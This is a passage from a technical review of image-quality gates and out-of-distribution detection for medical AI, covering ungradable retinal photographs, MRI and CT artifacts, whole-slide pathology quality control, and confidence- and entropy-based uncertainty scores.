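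| Patients without an answer | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | Se | Sp |
| Counted as referrals | Se(1 − d) + d | Sp(1 − h) |
| Counted as failures | Se(1 − d) | Sp(1 − h) |

In the German study, 313 patients had more than mild disease. IDx-DR flagged 165 of them, missed 18 and gave no answer for 130. Leaving out the 130 gives a sensitivity of 165/183, or 90.2%. Counting them as referrals gives 295/313, or 94.2%, and counting them as failures gives 165/313, or 52.7%. The same calculation for three of the studies gives these pairs of sensitivity and specificity:

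| Study | Left out | Counted as referrals | Counted as failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abràmoff and colleagues | 87.4% / 89.5% | 88.0% / 86.3% | 83.2% / 86.3% |
| Poschkamp and colleagues | 90.2% / 83.0% | 94.2% / 56.9% | 52.7% / 56.9% |
| Krogh and colleagues | 80.0% / 89.0% | 84.2% / 72.6% | 63.2% / 72.6% |

The first row uses raw counts, whereas the trial's published figures of 87.2% and 90.7% come from a statistical model. In the last row, people decided which photographs were ungradable. When Krogh and colleagues instead kept every photograph and the software's answer for it, sensitivity was 73.7%, so removing the ungradable ones raised it by about six points. With only 19 diseased eyes in the sample, that difference could easily be due to chance.

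Excluding rejected patients from the analysis inflates a system's measured performance more when the system rejects more of them. This made little difference in the American trial, but in the German study it hid most of the system's practical weakness. Counting rejections as referrals can also mislead, because a gate that rejected everyone would reach 100% sensitivity. The problem would show only in the specificity, which would be zero, and in the number of patients referred to specialists. In the German study, IDx-DR would have sent 900 of 1,716 patients to an ophthalmologist, 571 of them because it gave no result.

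Studies still commonly leave out the rejected images. *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment* (2025) cites a review that found nearly 31 studies doing so. Brant and colleagues also base their headline figures for severe disease, 97.0% sensitivity and 96.4% specificity, on gradable photographs only, but they publish the rejection rate alongside.

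### Who gets rejected

Age is the clearest factor in whether a retinal photograph is gradable. ARDA rejected 32.5% of photographs from people over 60 and 14.9% from younger people. In *Diabetic retinopathy at diagnosis of type 2 diabetes in Scotland* (2012), people with ungradable images were 72 years old on average. Small pupils and clouding inside the eye become more common with age and with years of diabetes.

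Cataract, a clouding of the lens, is a frequent cause of ungradable images. It was present in 21 of the 50 eyes that human graders found ungradable at the Indian health centre. In the IDx-DR trial, patients with cloudy lenses needed more imaging attempts and more often needed drops to dilate their pupils. In *Diagnostic test accuracy of diabetic retinopathy screening by physician graders* (2019), where physicians graded photographs from a hand-held camera, these drops cut the share of patients with at least one ungradable eye from 31.0% to 11.4%.

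The evidence on ethnicity is more limited. *UK Biobank retinal imaging grading* reports that people with an ungradable photograph or retinal scan were more likely to be non-White, but they were also older, more deprived and in worse health, and most of them did not have diabetes. In the IDx-DR trial, Black participants made up 47% of the 73 people without a complete result and 28% of everyone else. Abràmoff and colleagues write that race did not differ significantly between the groups, although a simple comparison of these two shares gives a p-value of about 0.001. But 40 of the 73 lacked the reference diagnosis, so the imbalance can't be attributed to the quality gate.

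The evidence is mixed on whether patients with rejected images are more likely to have disease. In the German study, 23% of patients who received no result had more than mild disease, compared with 16% of the others. *Prevalence of diabetic retinopathy and diabetic macular edema* (2018) followed up 799 American Indian and Alaska Native patients with ungradable images and found that sight-threatening disease was not substantially more common among them. Still, the German figures are reason enough not to assume that a rejection is probably harmless.

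### Wrong answers and missing answers

A gate can make a system's answers more accurate by reducing how many it gives. Brant and colleagues acknowledge that ARDA's gate favours the accuracy of the disease model in this way. A fair objection is that a strict gate only replaces harm from wrong answers with harm from missing ones. A patient with retinopathy who gets no answer and never sees a specialist goes untreated, just like a patient the system wrongly cleared. This harm also falls mostly on older people and those with cataract.

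There is good evidence that retakes limit the harm from rejected photographs, provided that the clinic can use pupil-dilating drops. Referral is less dependable. Krogh and colleagues invited all 220 of their patients to a second screening by an ophthalmologist, offered several dates and paid for transport, but 37 (17%) still didn't attend. The invitation wasn't limited to patients with rejected photographs, but there is little reason to expect that group to attend more reliably. The true sensitivity of a screening programme therefore lies between the values in the "referrals" and "failures" columns above.

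A specialist could also read the rejected photographs before anyone has to travel, as in the revised Thai protocol. In Brant and colleagues' sample, this would have settled at least 351 of ARDA's 947 rejections. Some ungradable results come from rules that have little to do with image quality. EyeArt, another commercial system, reports both eyes as ungradable if one of them is. *Comparison of Validity and Reliability of Manual Consensus Grading* (2025) avoided this by uploading the same eye's photographs twice.

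RetCAD, which Poschkamp and colleagues tested on the same patients as IDx-DR, gives every photograph a disease score and attaches a warning to poor ones. With the manufacturer's settings, it missed 80 patients with more than mild disease. With a much lower referral threshold, it would have missed about as many as IDx-DR while sending 766 patients to an ophthalmologist instead of 900. The researchers chose that threshold using the same patients, which makes the result look better than it should, and RetCAD's manufacturer provided the analyses free of charge. The comparison still suggests that many photographs rejected by a strict quality gate contain useful information.

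## Detecting motion, metal and acquisition artifacts in MRI and CT

MRI and CT scanners compute their images from many separate measurements, rather than recording them directly as a retinal camera does. A few bad measurements can therefore spoil parts of the image far from where the problem arose.

### How the artifacts arise

An MRI scanner measures spatial frequencies, which are wave patterns of different widths that add up to the image. It collects them line by line, often over several minutes, and a Fourier transform then turns them into an image. This calculation assumes that the patient kept still. Suppose a head moves back and forth by a distance d, so that the scanner records every second line in the shifted position. If ρ(x) is the true image along the direction of movement and L is the width of the field of view, the scanner produces

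½[ρ(x) + ρ(x − d)] + ½[ρ(x − L/2) − ρ(x − L/2 − d)]

The first bracket superimposes the two positions of the head, which looks like blur. The second is the difference between the two positions, shifted by half the field of view. It appears as a faint copy of the head's edges, called a ghost. Less regular movement spreads ripples across the image.

Metal distorts MRI images by changing the magnetic field. The scanner locates signals by applying a gradient G, which makes the field slightly stronger from one side to the other. If an implant changes the field by ΔB, the signal appears ΔB/G away from its true position. With a gradient of 10 millitesla per metre, an error of 0.01 millitesla moves the signal by 1 mm. Close to the metal, the errors are much larger, and the image shows warped shapes, dark holes and bright bands.

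In CT, metal causes streaks through beam hardening and photon starvation. The scanner measures how many X-rays get through the body along each line and takes the logarithm to find the total absorption. Beam hardening occurs because metal absorbs low-energy X-rays more readily, so the remaining beam penetrates more easily. For example, if a metal plate lets through 10% of low-energy photons and 50% of high-energy photons, one plate transmits 30% of a beam with equal numbers of each, an absorption of 1.20. Two plates transmit 13%, an absorption of 2.04 instead of the expected 2.41. Lines that cross two implants therefore look too transparent, which leaves a dark streak between the implants. Photon starvation occurs when so few photons get through the metal that the measurement is noisy. A count of N photons has a random error of about √N, so the error is 1% for 10,000 photons but 20% for 25.

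Movement during a CT scan produces doubled edges and streaks, because views from different angles show the organ in different places.

Some faults leave the image sharp but incomplete. The field of view may cut off part of an organ, or the scan may start before the contrast dye has reached the tissue of interest. A measure of sharpness won't catch these faults, so detecting them requires classifiers that check the image's content. Mitsuyama and colleagues built such classifiers for cut-off lungs, and Wen and colleagues built them for contrast dye.

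### Hand-designed quality measures

*MRIQC* (Esteban, Birman and colleagues, 2017) introduced a free tool of the same name that labels T1-weighted brain scans, a standard type of MRI for showing anatomy, as "accept" or "exclude". The tool computes 64 numbers that describe noise, contrast, blur and similar properties, and a set of decision trees uses them to vote on the label. The most useful number describes the air around the head. Air gives no signal, so that part of the image should contain only noise, but ghosts of the head can extend into it.

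The team trained the classifier on 1,102 scans from 17 sites. Accuracy was about 84% when they split these scans at random, so that the test included sites used in training, and 76% when they held back whole sites. It was also 76% on 265 scans from two further sites, where accepting every scan would have scored 72%. The classifier caught only 21 of the 75 bad scans (28%) from those two sites. About 18% of the test scans had a ghosting artifact absent from the training data, and excluding them raised the share of bad scans caught to 46%.

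*Automated quality control of T1-weighted brain MRI scans for clinical research datasets* (Bhalerao, Gillis and colleagues, 2025) tested MRIQC and CAT12, a brain-analysis program that grades scan quality, on 2,438 scans of mostly older people from 11 sites. Because human raters had accepted 93% of the scans, the researchers used balanced accuracy, the average of the share of good scans accepted and the share of bad scans rejected. Averaged over the sites, it was 67.5% for MRIQC and 60% for CAT12. A new classifier that combined measures from both tools reached 78.2% on sites left out of its training. That may be slightly too high, because the researchers chose the classifier's features and settings using data from all sites.

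Hand-designed measures can also mistake anatomy for poor quality. In *Scalable quality control on processing of large diffusion-weighted and structural magnetic resonance imaging datasets* (2025), MRIQC rejected five of 1,560 scans, four of which a human rater had passed. All four showed features typical of ageing brains, such as large ventricles (the fluid-filled spaces inside the brain). Four scans is a very small sample, but a quality check with this tendency would reject scans from the patients a dementia model is meant for.

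### Training on simulated artifacts

Many hand-designed measures depend on software that first outlines the brain's tissues, and this software often fails on poor scans. Neural networks can work from the image itself but need many labelled examples, which researchers can make by damaging good scans. To simulate motion, they convert a scan back into spatial frequencies, alter some lines of the frequency data as if the head had moved, and recompute the image. *Res-MoCoDiff* (2025), for example, rotates groups of lines by up to 7 degrees and shifts them by up to 5 mm.

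In *Estimation of head motion in structural MRI*, Bricout, Ebrahimi Kahou and Bouix (2026) trained a network entirely on scans with simulated motion, making 300 versions of each of 449 clean scans. The network takes a whole 3D scan and estimates how far the head moved. They compared its estimates with neuroradiologists' quality scores for scans with real motion from another site. The rank correlation, which is 1 if both put the scans in the same order, was 0.71.

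That success depended on also varying the noise, blur and contrast of the training images. Trained without these variations, the network did better on simulated motion (an R² of 0.94 instead of 0.90), but its correlation with the neuroradiologists' scores was only 0.11. Good results on simulated artifacts are therefore poor evidence that a detector works on real ones.

Loizillon, Bottani and colleagues (2024), in *Automated MRI Quality Assessment of Brain T1-weighted MRI in Clinical Data Warehouses*, first trained separate networks on simulated motion, noise and poor contrast, then fine-tuned them on 3,660 labelled scans from routine care in Paris hospitals. On 385 other scans from the same archive, balanced accuracy was 87% for detecting bad scans and 79% for moderately flawed ones. This test does not show how well the networks would perform at an unseen hospital. Raters had removed 1,455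 of the original 5,500 images, mostly because they were truncated or already segmented, so a working system would need another check for those.

### Training on still and moving scans of the same people

The real-motion scans in Bricout and colleagues' test came from MR-ART, a public dataset made for this purpose. In *Movement-related artefacts (MR-ART) dataset*, Nárai, Hermann and colleagues (2022) scanned 148 healthy adults three times, first lying still, then nodding five times, and then nodding ten times. Because the same people appear in all three conditions, a detector can't succeed by learning which brains belong to people who move a lot.

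Two recent detectors were trained on MR-ART and then tested on ABIDE, the 17-site collection used to train MRIQC. *Attention-Gated Convolutional Networks for Scanner-Agnostic Quality Assessment* (Bakhale and Sao, 2026) describes one of them, a network that classifies 50 slices and takes a majority vote. It was 99.2% accurate on MR-ART, though the test left out scans of intermediate quality. On ABIDE its accuracy fell to 75.5%.

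Nithianandam, Kaur and Sao (2026), in *Interpretable Motion Artificat Detection in structural Brain MRI*, used a much simpler method with 209 adjustable parameters. It measures how sharply brightness changes at each point and counts the points in bins, from the smallest changes upwards. If h[n] is the count in bin n, their formula for a slice simplifies to

D = h[5]/h[1] − 1

A clean scan has large smooth areas, so most points fall in the first bin and D is close to −1. Motion adds ripples to these areas, which moves points into higher bins and raises D. A scan passes only if this slice-based check and a similar one on 3D blocks both accept it. The method was 94.3% accurate on MR-ART and 89% accurate on ABIDE, where it accepted no bad scans.

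The published counts and rates give these results on sites that supplied no training scans:

| Detector | Test scans | Bad scans caught | Good scans rejected | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRIQC | Two new sites | 28% | 5% | 61.4% |
| MRIQC | MR-ART | 25% | Under 1% | 62.2% |
| CAT12 | MR-ART | 63% | 2% | 80.5% |
| Bhalerao and colleagues | MR-ART | 75% | 64% | 55.9% |
| Bakhale and Sao | ABIDE | 85% | 34% | 75.5% |
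| Nithianandam and colleagues | ABIDE | 100% | 22% | 89.0% |

The simplest method did best, but its lead is less certain than it looks. The two ABIDE tests used small samples, and Nithianandam and colleagues found that noise too faint to see could change their method's decision. They present this as a sign of sensitivity, but it could also explain why the method rejects so many good scans.

Bhalerao and colleagues' classifier initially had the worst balanced accuracy, but it reached 88.5% after they added six MR-ART scans to its training data. A hospital may therefore gain more from labeling a few of its own scans than from looking for a better detector. The poor initial result may be partly due to a difference in standards. The MR-ART neuroradiologists judged whether a scan was usable for diagnosis, which is probably a more lenient standard than whether software can measure it reliably.

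### Catching the problem before the patient leaves

Nárai and colleagues cite a study in which 19.8% of clinical MRI examinations included a sequence repeated because of motion, at an estimated cost of $115,000 per scanner per year. Repeating a scan is easiest while the patient is still in the scanner. Volumetric navigators, quick low-resolution scans taken during the main one, can measure motion at that point. The scanner compares them to track the head and correct for its movement. Bricout and colleagues note that navigators require a special scan sequence and miss movement that occurs between them.

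Software could also check each scan as soon as it finishes. Nithianandam and colleagues' method takes about 50 seconds, compared with roughly five minutes for a structural scan, but they did not test it at a scanner. If 7% of scans were bad, as in Bhalerao and colleagues' data, and the error rates on ABIDE held, the method would flag about three good scans for every bad one. A technologist would therefore need to look at a flagged scan before repeating it.

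Choi, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *Development and Validation of a Deep-Learning-Based Algorithm*, developed a network that detects and classifies metal implants in the CT scout image, before the scan itself. A warning at that stage leaves time to change the scan settings.

McKeown, Gach and colleagues (2024), in *Small metal artifact detection and inpainting in cardiac CT images*, set out to find the artifacts caused by the metal leads of implanted defibrillators and fill in the anatomy. They worked on finished images because the scanner's built-in correction does not reduce these artifacts enough, and more advanced corrections need the raw X-ray measurements. A diagnostic model should still treat the filled-in region as missing information, since the software has estimated what was there.

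### How far human raters agree

Most of these detectors learn from human quality ratings, and nearly all tests of the detectors depend on such ratings. Studies usually measure how well ratings agree with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, or with the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of variation in the ratings that comes from real differences between scans.

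Esteban and colleagues had two experts rate the same 100 ABIDE scans. Joshi, G and colleagues (2026) compared six raters on 100 ABIDE scans in *Development of reference Image Quality Metrics for quantitative MRI research using MRIQC*. *Reproducible Brain Charts* (2025) describes a larger comparison for a data resource on brain development. Sanchez, Mihailov and colleagues (2026) tested three raters on fetal scans in *Data quality biases normative models derived from fetal brain MRI*.

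| Study | Raters | Scans | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Esteban and colleagues | 2 | 100 | Kappa 0.39 with three labels, 0.51 with two |
| Joshi and colleagues | 6 | 100 | Unanimous on 21 scans |
| *Reproducible Brain Charts* | 6 | 1,896 | Average kappa 0.71 |
| Bricout and colleagues | 3 | 50 | ICC 0.88 |
| Sanchez and colleagues | 3 | 25 | ICC 0.75 |

Bricout and colleagues' figure is for the average of three raters and corresponds to about 0.72 for a single rater, close to Sanchez and colleagues' result. Training can raise agreement. In an earlier study with the fetal rating protocol, the ICC rose from 0.63 at the training session to 0.89 after the raters discussed their disagreements.

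Disagreement between raters limits the accuracy that a test can show. If two raters sort scans into good and bad, and each is independently wrong 11% of the time, they will agree on about 80% of scans. A perfect detector scored against one of them would appear to be only 89% accurate. Averaging several raters' scores raises this limit, but a test that uses another detector's output as the reference measures only how well the two detectors agree. *BrainQCNet* (2024) used MRIQC's predictions as the reference for 799 scans, even though MRIQC had missed most of the bad scans in its own test.

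### When a visible artifact and a model's error come apart

Even a perfect rating of image quality would not show whether a model's answer is right. A streak from a hip implant leaves the liver readable, so rejecting the scan would discard an image that a liver model could use. Streaks from defibrillator leads fall on the heart, where McKeown and colleagues needed to measure movement. A gate that only checks for streaks would treat both cases alike.

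Mild motion can bias a measurement without making the scan look bad. Bricout and colleagues used standard software to measure the thickness of the cortex, the brain's outer layer. After adjusting for age and sex, they found that more estimated motion was associated with a thinner cortex in 12 of 15 datasets. In MR-ART, each extra unit on their motion scale was associated with a loss of about 0.12 mm, in a layer only about 2.5 mm thick. Differences between people are unlikely to explain that result, because MR-ART contains still and moving scans of the same people. Bricout and colleagues also cite earlier studies that linked motion to brain measurements even in scans that raters had judged free of artifacts. Children and people with ADHD, autism or schizophrenia tend to move more, so the bias from motion could be mistaken for a real feature of these groups.

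Checking that the software ran properly offers limited protection against motion artifacts. *Investigating the impact of motion in the scanner on brain age predictions* processed 434 MR-ART scans, about 290 of them taken while people nodded. Only 27 scans failed the checks on outlining the brain and aligning it with a template, so at least 90% of the scans with motion passed.

Sanchez and colleagues found a similar problem in growth charts for the fetal brain. They rated the quality of 635 scans from 0 to 4 and built charts from the best 314, then from larger groups that included poorer scans. The poorer scans shifted the curves, most near the bottom of the normal range, where doctors look to judge whether a structure is abnormally small. Changes in sample size alone did not explain the shift. The outlines of the brain structures often looked correct, so anyone checking them would have had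 little reason to exclude the scans.

Researchers comparing groups can keep such scans and include the estimated motion in their statistics. This considerably improved Bricout and colleagues' model of cortical thickness in nine of the 15 datasets and did no appreciable harm in the others. It helps less with a single patient, because an average trend can't show how much of that patient's thinning is real. If the diagnosis depends on a fraction of a millimetre, repeating the scan is safer than correcting the measurement.

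## Quality control of whole-slide pathology images

Pathologists diagnose most cancers by examining thin, stained slices of tissue on glass slides. A whole-slide image is a scan of such a slide at microscope resolution, with each pixel typically about a quarter of a micrometre wide. A piece of tissue 15 mm square therefore fills 60,000 by 60,000 pixels, or 3.6 billion in total.

A single quality score for an image as large as a whole slide can hide a serious fault, because one area may be blurred while the rest is sharp. Blur over empty glass, however, does no harm. Software therefore has to assess a slide region by region.

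### Where the faults come from

Nearly every slide has some faults. In *GrandQC*, Weng, Seper and colleagues (2024) trace most of them to slide preparation. Only poor focus arises during scanning, and it can also result from a badly cut section.

| Fault | Usual origin | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Fold, tear or thick area | Cutting the tissue | Cut a new section |
| Pale or uneven stain | Staining, or years in storage | Restain |
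| Air bubble | Mounting the cover glass | Remount |
| Pen marks, dust, fingerprints | Handling before the scan | Clean and rescan |
| Out-of-focus area | Scanner or uneven section | Rescan |

A quality check is more useful if it identifies the type of fault, because a new scan won't remove dirt or ink lying over the tissue. Haghighat, Browning and colleagues (2022) make this point about old slides in *Automated quality assessment of large digitised histology cohorts by artificial intelligence*. Their pathologists found 9% of 107 archived prostate slides unusable, compared with 2% of 91 new ones from the same hospital.

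### From scan to usable tissue

The software first separates tissue from empty glass, often with a threshold on colour saturation, because stained tissue is more colourful than glass. It then cuts the tissue into tiles a few hundred pixels wide, because the whole image is too large for a neural network. A model labels each tile or outlines the faults in it pixel by pixel, and the software combines the results into a mask of usable tissue. Finally, a rule determines whether the diagnostic model receives the whole slide or only the usable tissue, or whether the slide must be rescanned first.

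The step that finds tissue on a slide can remove the faults that later steps look for. In *Reliable Benchmarking of Artifact Detection in Computational Pathology*, Moutselos and Maglogiannis (2026) rebuilt a published fault detector and added a tissue finder that used saturation and brightness. The tissue finder discarded 41.4% of the out-of-focus area that annotators had marked, but only 2.6% of the air bubbles. Blur makes tissue paler and brighter, so it looks like glass. The detector caught 89% of the remaining blurred area, but this was only 53% of all the blurred area marked. Changing the thresholds wouldn't solve the problem, because blur alters the same properties that the tissue finder measures.

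Quality control can also flag normal tissue as faulty. Parreño Centeno, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Quality-Control Policies Shape Model Behaviour in Computational Pathology*, summarise a case in which a detector did this after a saturation threshold left fat and the lung's air sacs out of its training data. GrandQC, built by Weng and colleagues, finds tissue with a neural network instead of a saturation threshold. Its Dice score was 0.957 on 100 test slides. The Dice score measures the overlap between two outlined areas A and B as 2|A∩B| / (|A| + |B|), from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical outlines.

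### HistoQC, PathProfiler and GrandQC

HistoQC is free software from 2019 that uses classical image analysis. Users combine its modules into their own pipelines, according to *SliDL*. The version used in *Impact of Tissue Thickness on Computational Quantification of Features* computes 90 measures per slide and compares the slide's colours with those of reference images.

Haghighat and colleagues found that hand-designed measures of this kind often confuse one fault with another. Ink, dirt and pale stain reduce the variation in an image just as blur does, so the software may recommend a pointless rescan. Healthy tissue without glands can look unusable for the same reason. Measures that identify folds by their darkness miss pale folds and flag thick tissue.

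PathProfiler is trained on pathologists' ratings. For each tile, a neural network predicts whether a pathologist could use it for diagnosis, how severe any focus or stain problem is, and whether there is a fold or another fault. Simple regression models then turn the averages and spread of these predictions into scores for the whole slide.

GrandQC outlines faults pixel by pixel and sorts them into five groups, including folds, pen marks and out-of-focus areas. The table also includes TileNet, which Parreño Centeno and colleagues introduced in November 2026. TileNet uses one class for all faults and lets the user set the rule for keeping a tile.

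| Tool | Training data | Test data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| HistoQC | Hand-designed measures | 49 slides | Dice 0.54 for faults |
| PathProfiler | Most of 1,711 tiles and 60% of 198 slides, one hospital | The other 40% of the slides | AUROC 0.987 for usability |
| GrandQC | 420 slides from several sources | 318 slides, one department | Dice 0.92–0.94 for fault-free tissue |
| TileNet | 1,350 regions from 947 slides | 311 regions from 247 slides | Dice 0.41–0.46 for faults |

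These results can't be used to rank the tools. PathProfiler's AUROC is based on very few bad slides, because only 12 of the 198 were unusable and about five of those would have been in the test set. Weng and colleagues call GrandQC superior by a large margin after comparing its score with HistoQC's 0.54 from another group's test, but GrandQC's score measures overlap for clean tissue and HistoQC's measures overlap for faults. If 5% of a slide is faulty, a detector that finds no faults gets a Dice score of 0.97 for clean tissue and 0 for faults. GrandQC's score is still meaningful because its test slides had many more faults than that, which a technician had produced on purpose. Weng and colleagues also ran HistoQC and PathProfiler on those slides, and GrandQC did better than both, which is stronger evidence.

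PathProfiler and GrandQC have since been tested under less favourable conditions. Browning, Jesus and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence-Based Quality Assessment of Histopathology Whole-Slide Images within a Clinical Workflow*, ran PathProfiler for three weeks in the Oxford laboratory that had supplied its training slides. It flagged 83 of 1,254 slides. A pathologist found a severe problem in 16 of these, a minor one in 26 and nothing significant in 41. Large surgical specimens accounted for 39 of the 41 false alarms, whereas PathProfiler was trained mostly on prostate needle biopsies. All 26 flagged prostate biopsies had a real problem, and all improved after cleaning and one or two rescans. Because these figures cover only flagged slides, they don't show how many bad slides PathProfiler missed.

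Moutselos and Maglogiannis tested GrandQC on public slides that another group had annotated. GrandQC detected 96.4% of the faulty area, but 38% of the area it flagged was not annotated as faulty. Its Dice score was 0.755 (95% interval 0.618 to 0.831). The interval is wide because four of the 24 slides contain 70% of the faulty area. Developers of a rival detector had reported that it beat GrandQC on these slides, with Dice scores of 0.784 and 0.762. In Moutselos and Maglogiannis's reproduction, GrandQC led by 0.755 to 0.688. Neither lead is large enough to show which tool is better.

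Parreño Centeno and colleagues also ran GrandQC on their own test regions, where it scored 0.24 to 0.29 below TileNet, or about 0.2 at best. It scored 0.755 in Moutselos and Maglogiannis's study, probably partly because they pooled all pixels, whereas Parreño Centeno and colleagues averaged over regions, so a tiny fault counted as much as a huge one. The newer study also counted more kinds of fault, such as marks from the cutting blade.

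Speed is no longer much of an obstacle. PathProfiler needs about 10 seconds for a typical prostate biopsy slide, and GrandQC needs less than a minute on a consumer graphics card. In *GrandQC adaptation as an artificial intelligence tool for quantitative artifact detection*, a Portuguese laboratory ran GrandQC on all 544 biopsy slides from one day. The median time was 24 seconds per slide, so the day's slides would take roughly three and a half hours on one computer.

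### How much of a fault is too much

Even with a perfect outline of the faults, a rule is needed to decide which tiles to discard. Parreño Centeno and colleagues tried one that kept a tile if at most 1% of it was faulty and at least half was tissue. Under this rule, TileNet's outlines and hand-drawn outlines led to the same decision for 89–94% of tiles, although TileNet's outlines were often poor.

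They then asked a pathologist from another institution to judge 100 tiles without seeing the outlines. The pathologist called 43 usable and 45 unusable, and was uncertain about the rest. When applied to the hand-drawn outlines, the rule kept only one of the unusable tiles but discarded 22 of the 43 usable ones. Nearly all of those 22 were between 5% and 10% faulty, so a looser threshold might have kept them, though a better detector would not have. Every tile in the sample was either free of faults or at least about 5% faulty, so the sample can't show how pathologists would judge smaller faults.

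### What faults do to a diagnostic model

Schömig-Markiefka, Pryalukhin and colleagues (2021), in *Quality control stress test for deep learning-based diagnostic model in digital pathology*, added simulated faults to tiles from six datasets and tested a prostate cancer model on the altered tiles. They used only tiles that the model had originally classified correctly, so every error was due to the added fault. At the two lowest levels of blur, which pathologists still found tolerable, the model missed 0.7% and 5% of tumour tiles. All the other faults, including dust, threads and fingerprints, also reduced accuracy.

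Many tumours cover many tiles, so losing 5% of them would often leave the slide's diagnosis unchanged. But the tumour tiles that the model missed because of blur tended to contain at most one gland of tumour, or tumour that closely resembled healthy tissue. Blur is therefore most dangerous on slides where the cancer is small or hard to recognise.

Masking image faults can prevent false alarms. When Weng and colleagues applied existing cancer models to benign tissue, faults led to false tumour findings in 7 of 33 colorectal regions and 18 of 105 lung regions. After GrandQC masked the faults, there were none. This benefit is unsurprising, because a model can't report a tumour in an area it never receives. Weng and colleagues also blurred parts of 247 tumour regions and found that masking made the models' outlines more accurate overall. They acknowledge that masking doesn't help a model detect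 anything in the masked area.

Other experiments give less support for strict filtering. Parreño Centeno and colleagues trained a model on 4,000 tiles from each of 244 slides to find cancer that had spread to lymph nodes. With randomly chosen tiles, the AUROC was 0.758. Leaving out tiles that were more than half empty raised it to 0.839, but leaving out tiles that were more than 0.1% faulty lowered it by 0.047. The study doesn't establish why, but tiles with tissue may contain traces of faults more often than empty ones, so the strict filter would have left the model with more empty glass.

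In a related test, they removed mostly empty tiles from the input of a model they had already trained. On one slide with cancer, these tiles made up 19.5% of the input but received 94.9% of the weight when the model combined its tiles. Without them, the estimated probability of cancer fell from 96% to 15%, and the model missed the cancer. Its earlier correct answer had evidently relied on a shortcut. Masking can thus lower a model's measured accuracy by removing such a shortcut, as removing printed text did for one of the chest X-ray classifiers.

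Strict filtering also reduces the amount of training data. For a lung cancer classifier, excluding every tile with a detected fault removed 43% of the tiles. When Parreño Centeno and colleagues trained on equal numbers of tiles, accuracy was 87.4% with strict exclusion, 89.2% when up to 5% of a tile could be faulty and 88.0% with no limit. They had more success pasting real folds, ink and other faults onto training tiles, which raised a tumour-outlining model's Dice score on badly damaged images from 0.836 to 0.896 without lowering it on the original images.

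### Masking a region or rejecting the slide

Masking the faulty areas keeps the rest of the slide available, which is sensible when the faults are small and the tissue is plentiful. However, the mask could cover the only tumour. In the Portuguese laboratory, the median slide had faults on 1.46% of its tissue. On a slide with one square centimetre of tissue, that is about 1.5 mm², enough to hide a tumour 1 mm across.

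Quality-control models sometimes flag tumour as an artefact. GrandQC initially misclassified the dark pigment of melanoma, a skin cancer, as air bubbles. Weng and colleagues added melanoma slides to the training data, but the error still occurs in some heavily pigmented tumours of the eye. They recommend ignoring the air-bubble class for these tumours, which is possible only because GrandQC labels each type of fault separately.

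As with poor retinal photographs, a positive finding still counts, but a negative result applies only to the tissue the model received. Weng and colleagues suggest alerting a pathologist when the masked area is large. That would catch a slide that is half out of focus, but not a small fold over a small tumour. If the task is to find tiny tumours, it seems safer to have a person check the masked tissue on every slide the model classifies as negative.

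Rejecting the slide avoids a false negative but delays the diagnosis. It makes most sense when the laboratory can fix the fault, as with the flagged biopsies in Oxford. If the section itself is damaged, there may be another one to scan, because laboratories routinely cut prostate biopsies at several depths.

### Flawless slides that still differ from the training data

A slide without folds, bubbles or blur can still be OOD if the laboratory uses a stronger stain or the scanner renders colours differently. Schömig-Markiefka and colleagues scanned slides from 51 patients on three machines and compared the tiles using the cancer model's features. The tiles grouped by scanner, even after standard software had matched their stain colours. The model still classified most of these tiles correctly, so a detectable difference between scanners doesn't necessarily lead to errors. But unusual stains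 and small changes in brightness or contrast substantially reduced its performance.

Fault detectors tend to miss such differences partly because of how developers train them. Haghighat and colleagues randomly shifted the colours of PathProfiler's training tiles, a common way to make a network less sensitive to colour. This should help it recognise a fold in slides from any laboratory, but it also makes the network less likely to react to an unfamiliar stain. PathProfiler also scores stain quality, but it does so by predicting whether a pathologist would find the stain adequate, so a crisp stain from another laboratory may well pass.

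Weng and colleagues state that GrandQC is not meant for differences in staining and recommend tools such as HistoQC for that. HistoQC is weaker at finding faults, but it is useful here because it compares a slide's colours with reference colours. The references would need to resemble the diagnostic model's training slides, because a colour that is acceptable to a pathologist can still be new to the model.

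Matching colours would not reveal a well-prepared slide of a type of tumour absent from the model's training data. Gutbrod and colleagues' benchmark of dividing cells tests this kind of change as well as changes of scanner. Detecting such a slide requires an OOD score for the diagnostic model itself. In *Implementing trust in non-small cell lung cancer diagnosis*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) use such a score to flag slides of healthy lung before their model assigns a type of cancer.

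## Scores from the model's own uncertainty

The OOD scores that need the least extra computation use numbers that a diagnostic model already computes for every image. These scores work when the model is less certain about an unfamiliar image than about a familiar one. This is often the case, but models are more certain about some unfamiliar images.

### Four scores from one set of logits

Softmax confidence, the largest class probability, is the simplest of these scores. An OOD score should be higher for stranger images, so the confidence has to be reversed, for example by subtracting it from 1. If a model with three classes gives logits of 4, 1 and 0, softmax turns them into probabilities of 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017. The confidence is 0.936 and the OOD score is 0.064.

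Entropy takes all the probabilities into account:

H = −(p_1 log p_1 + … + p_K log p_K)

Entropy is 0 if one class has a probability of 1, and reaches its maximum, log K, if all K classes are equally likely. With natural logarithms, the example has an entropy of 0.27 out of a possible 1.10. Entropy can separate images that have the same confidence. Probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 give 0.69, while 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 give 1.04. With only two classes, the confidence determines the entropy, so both scores rank images identically.

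Temperature scaling divides every logit by a number T before the softmax step:

p_k = e^(z_k/T) / (e^(z_1/T) + … + e^(z_K/T))

A T above 1 makes the probabilities more even. In the example, T = 2 lowers the confidence from 0.936 to 0.736. Developers usually use labelled images to choose a T that makes confidence match accuracy, so that, for example, about 80% of answers given with 80% confidence are right.

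Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker (2022), in *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification*, argue that such rescaling can't help to find a model's errors, because it only changes where the threshold must lie. That is strictly true for two classes. In the brain benchmark of Gutbrod and colleagues, which has two classes, temperature scaling left every average AUROC unchanged. With three or more classes, it can change which of two images looks more suspicious:

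| Logits | Confidence at T = 1 | Confidence at T = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 7, 7 | 0.91 | 0.58 |
| 10, 8, 0 | 0.88 | 0.65 |

In practice the effect seems small. Temperature scaling changed the average AUROCs by less than 0.015 in Gutbrod and colleagues' other two benchmarks, which have more classes.

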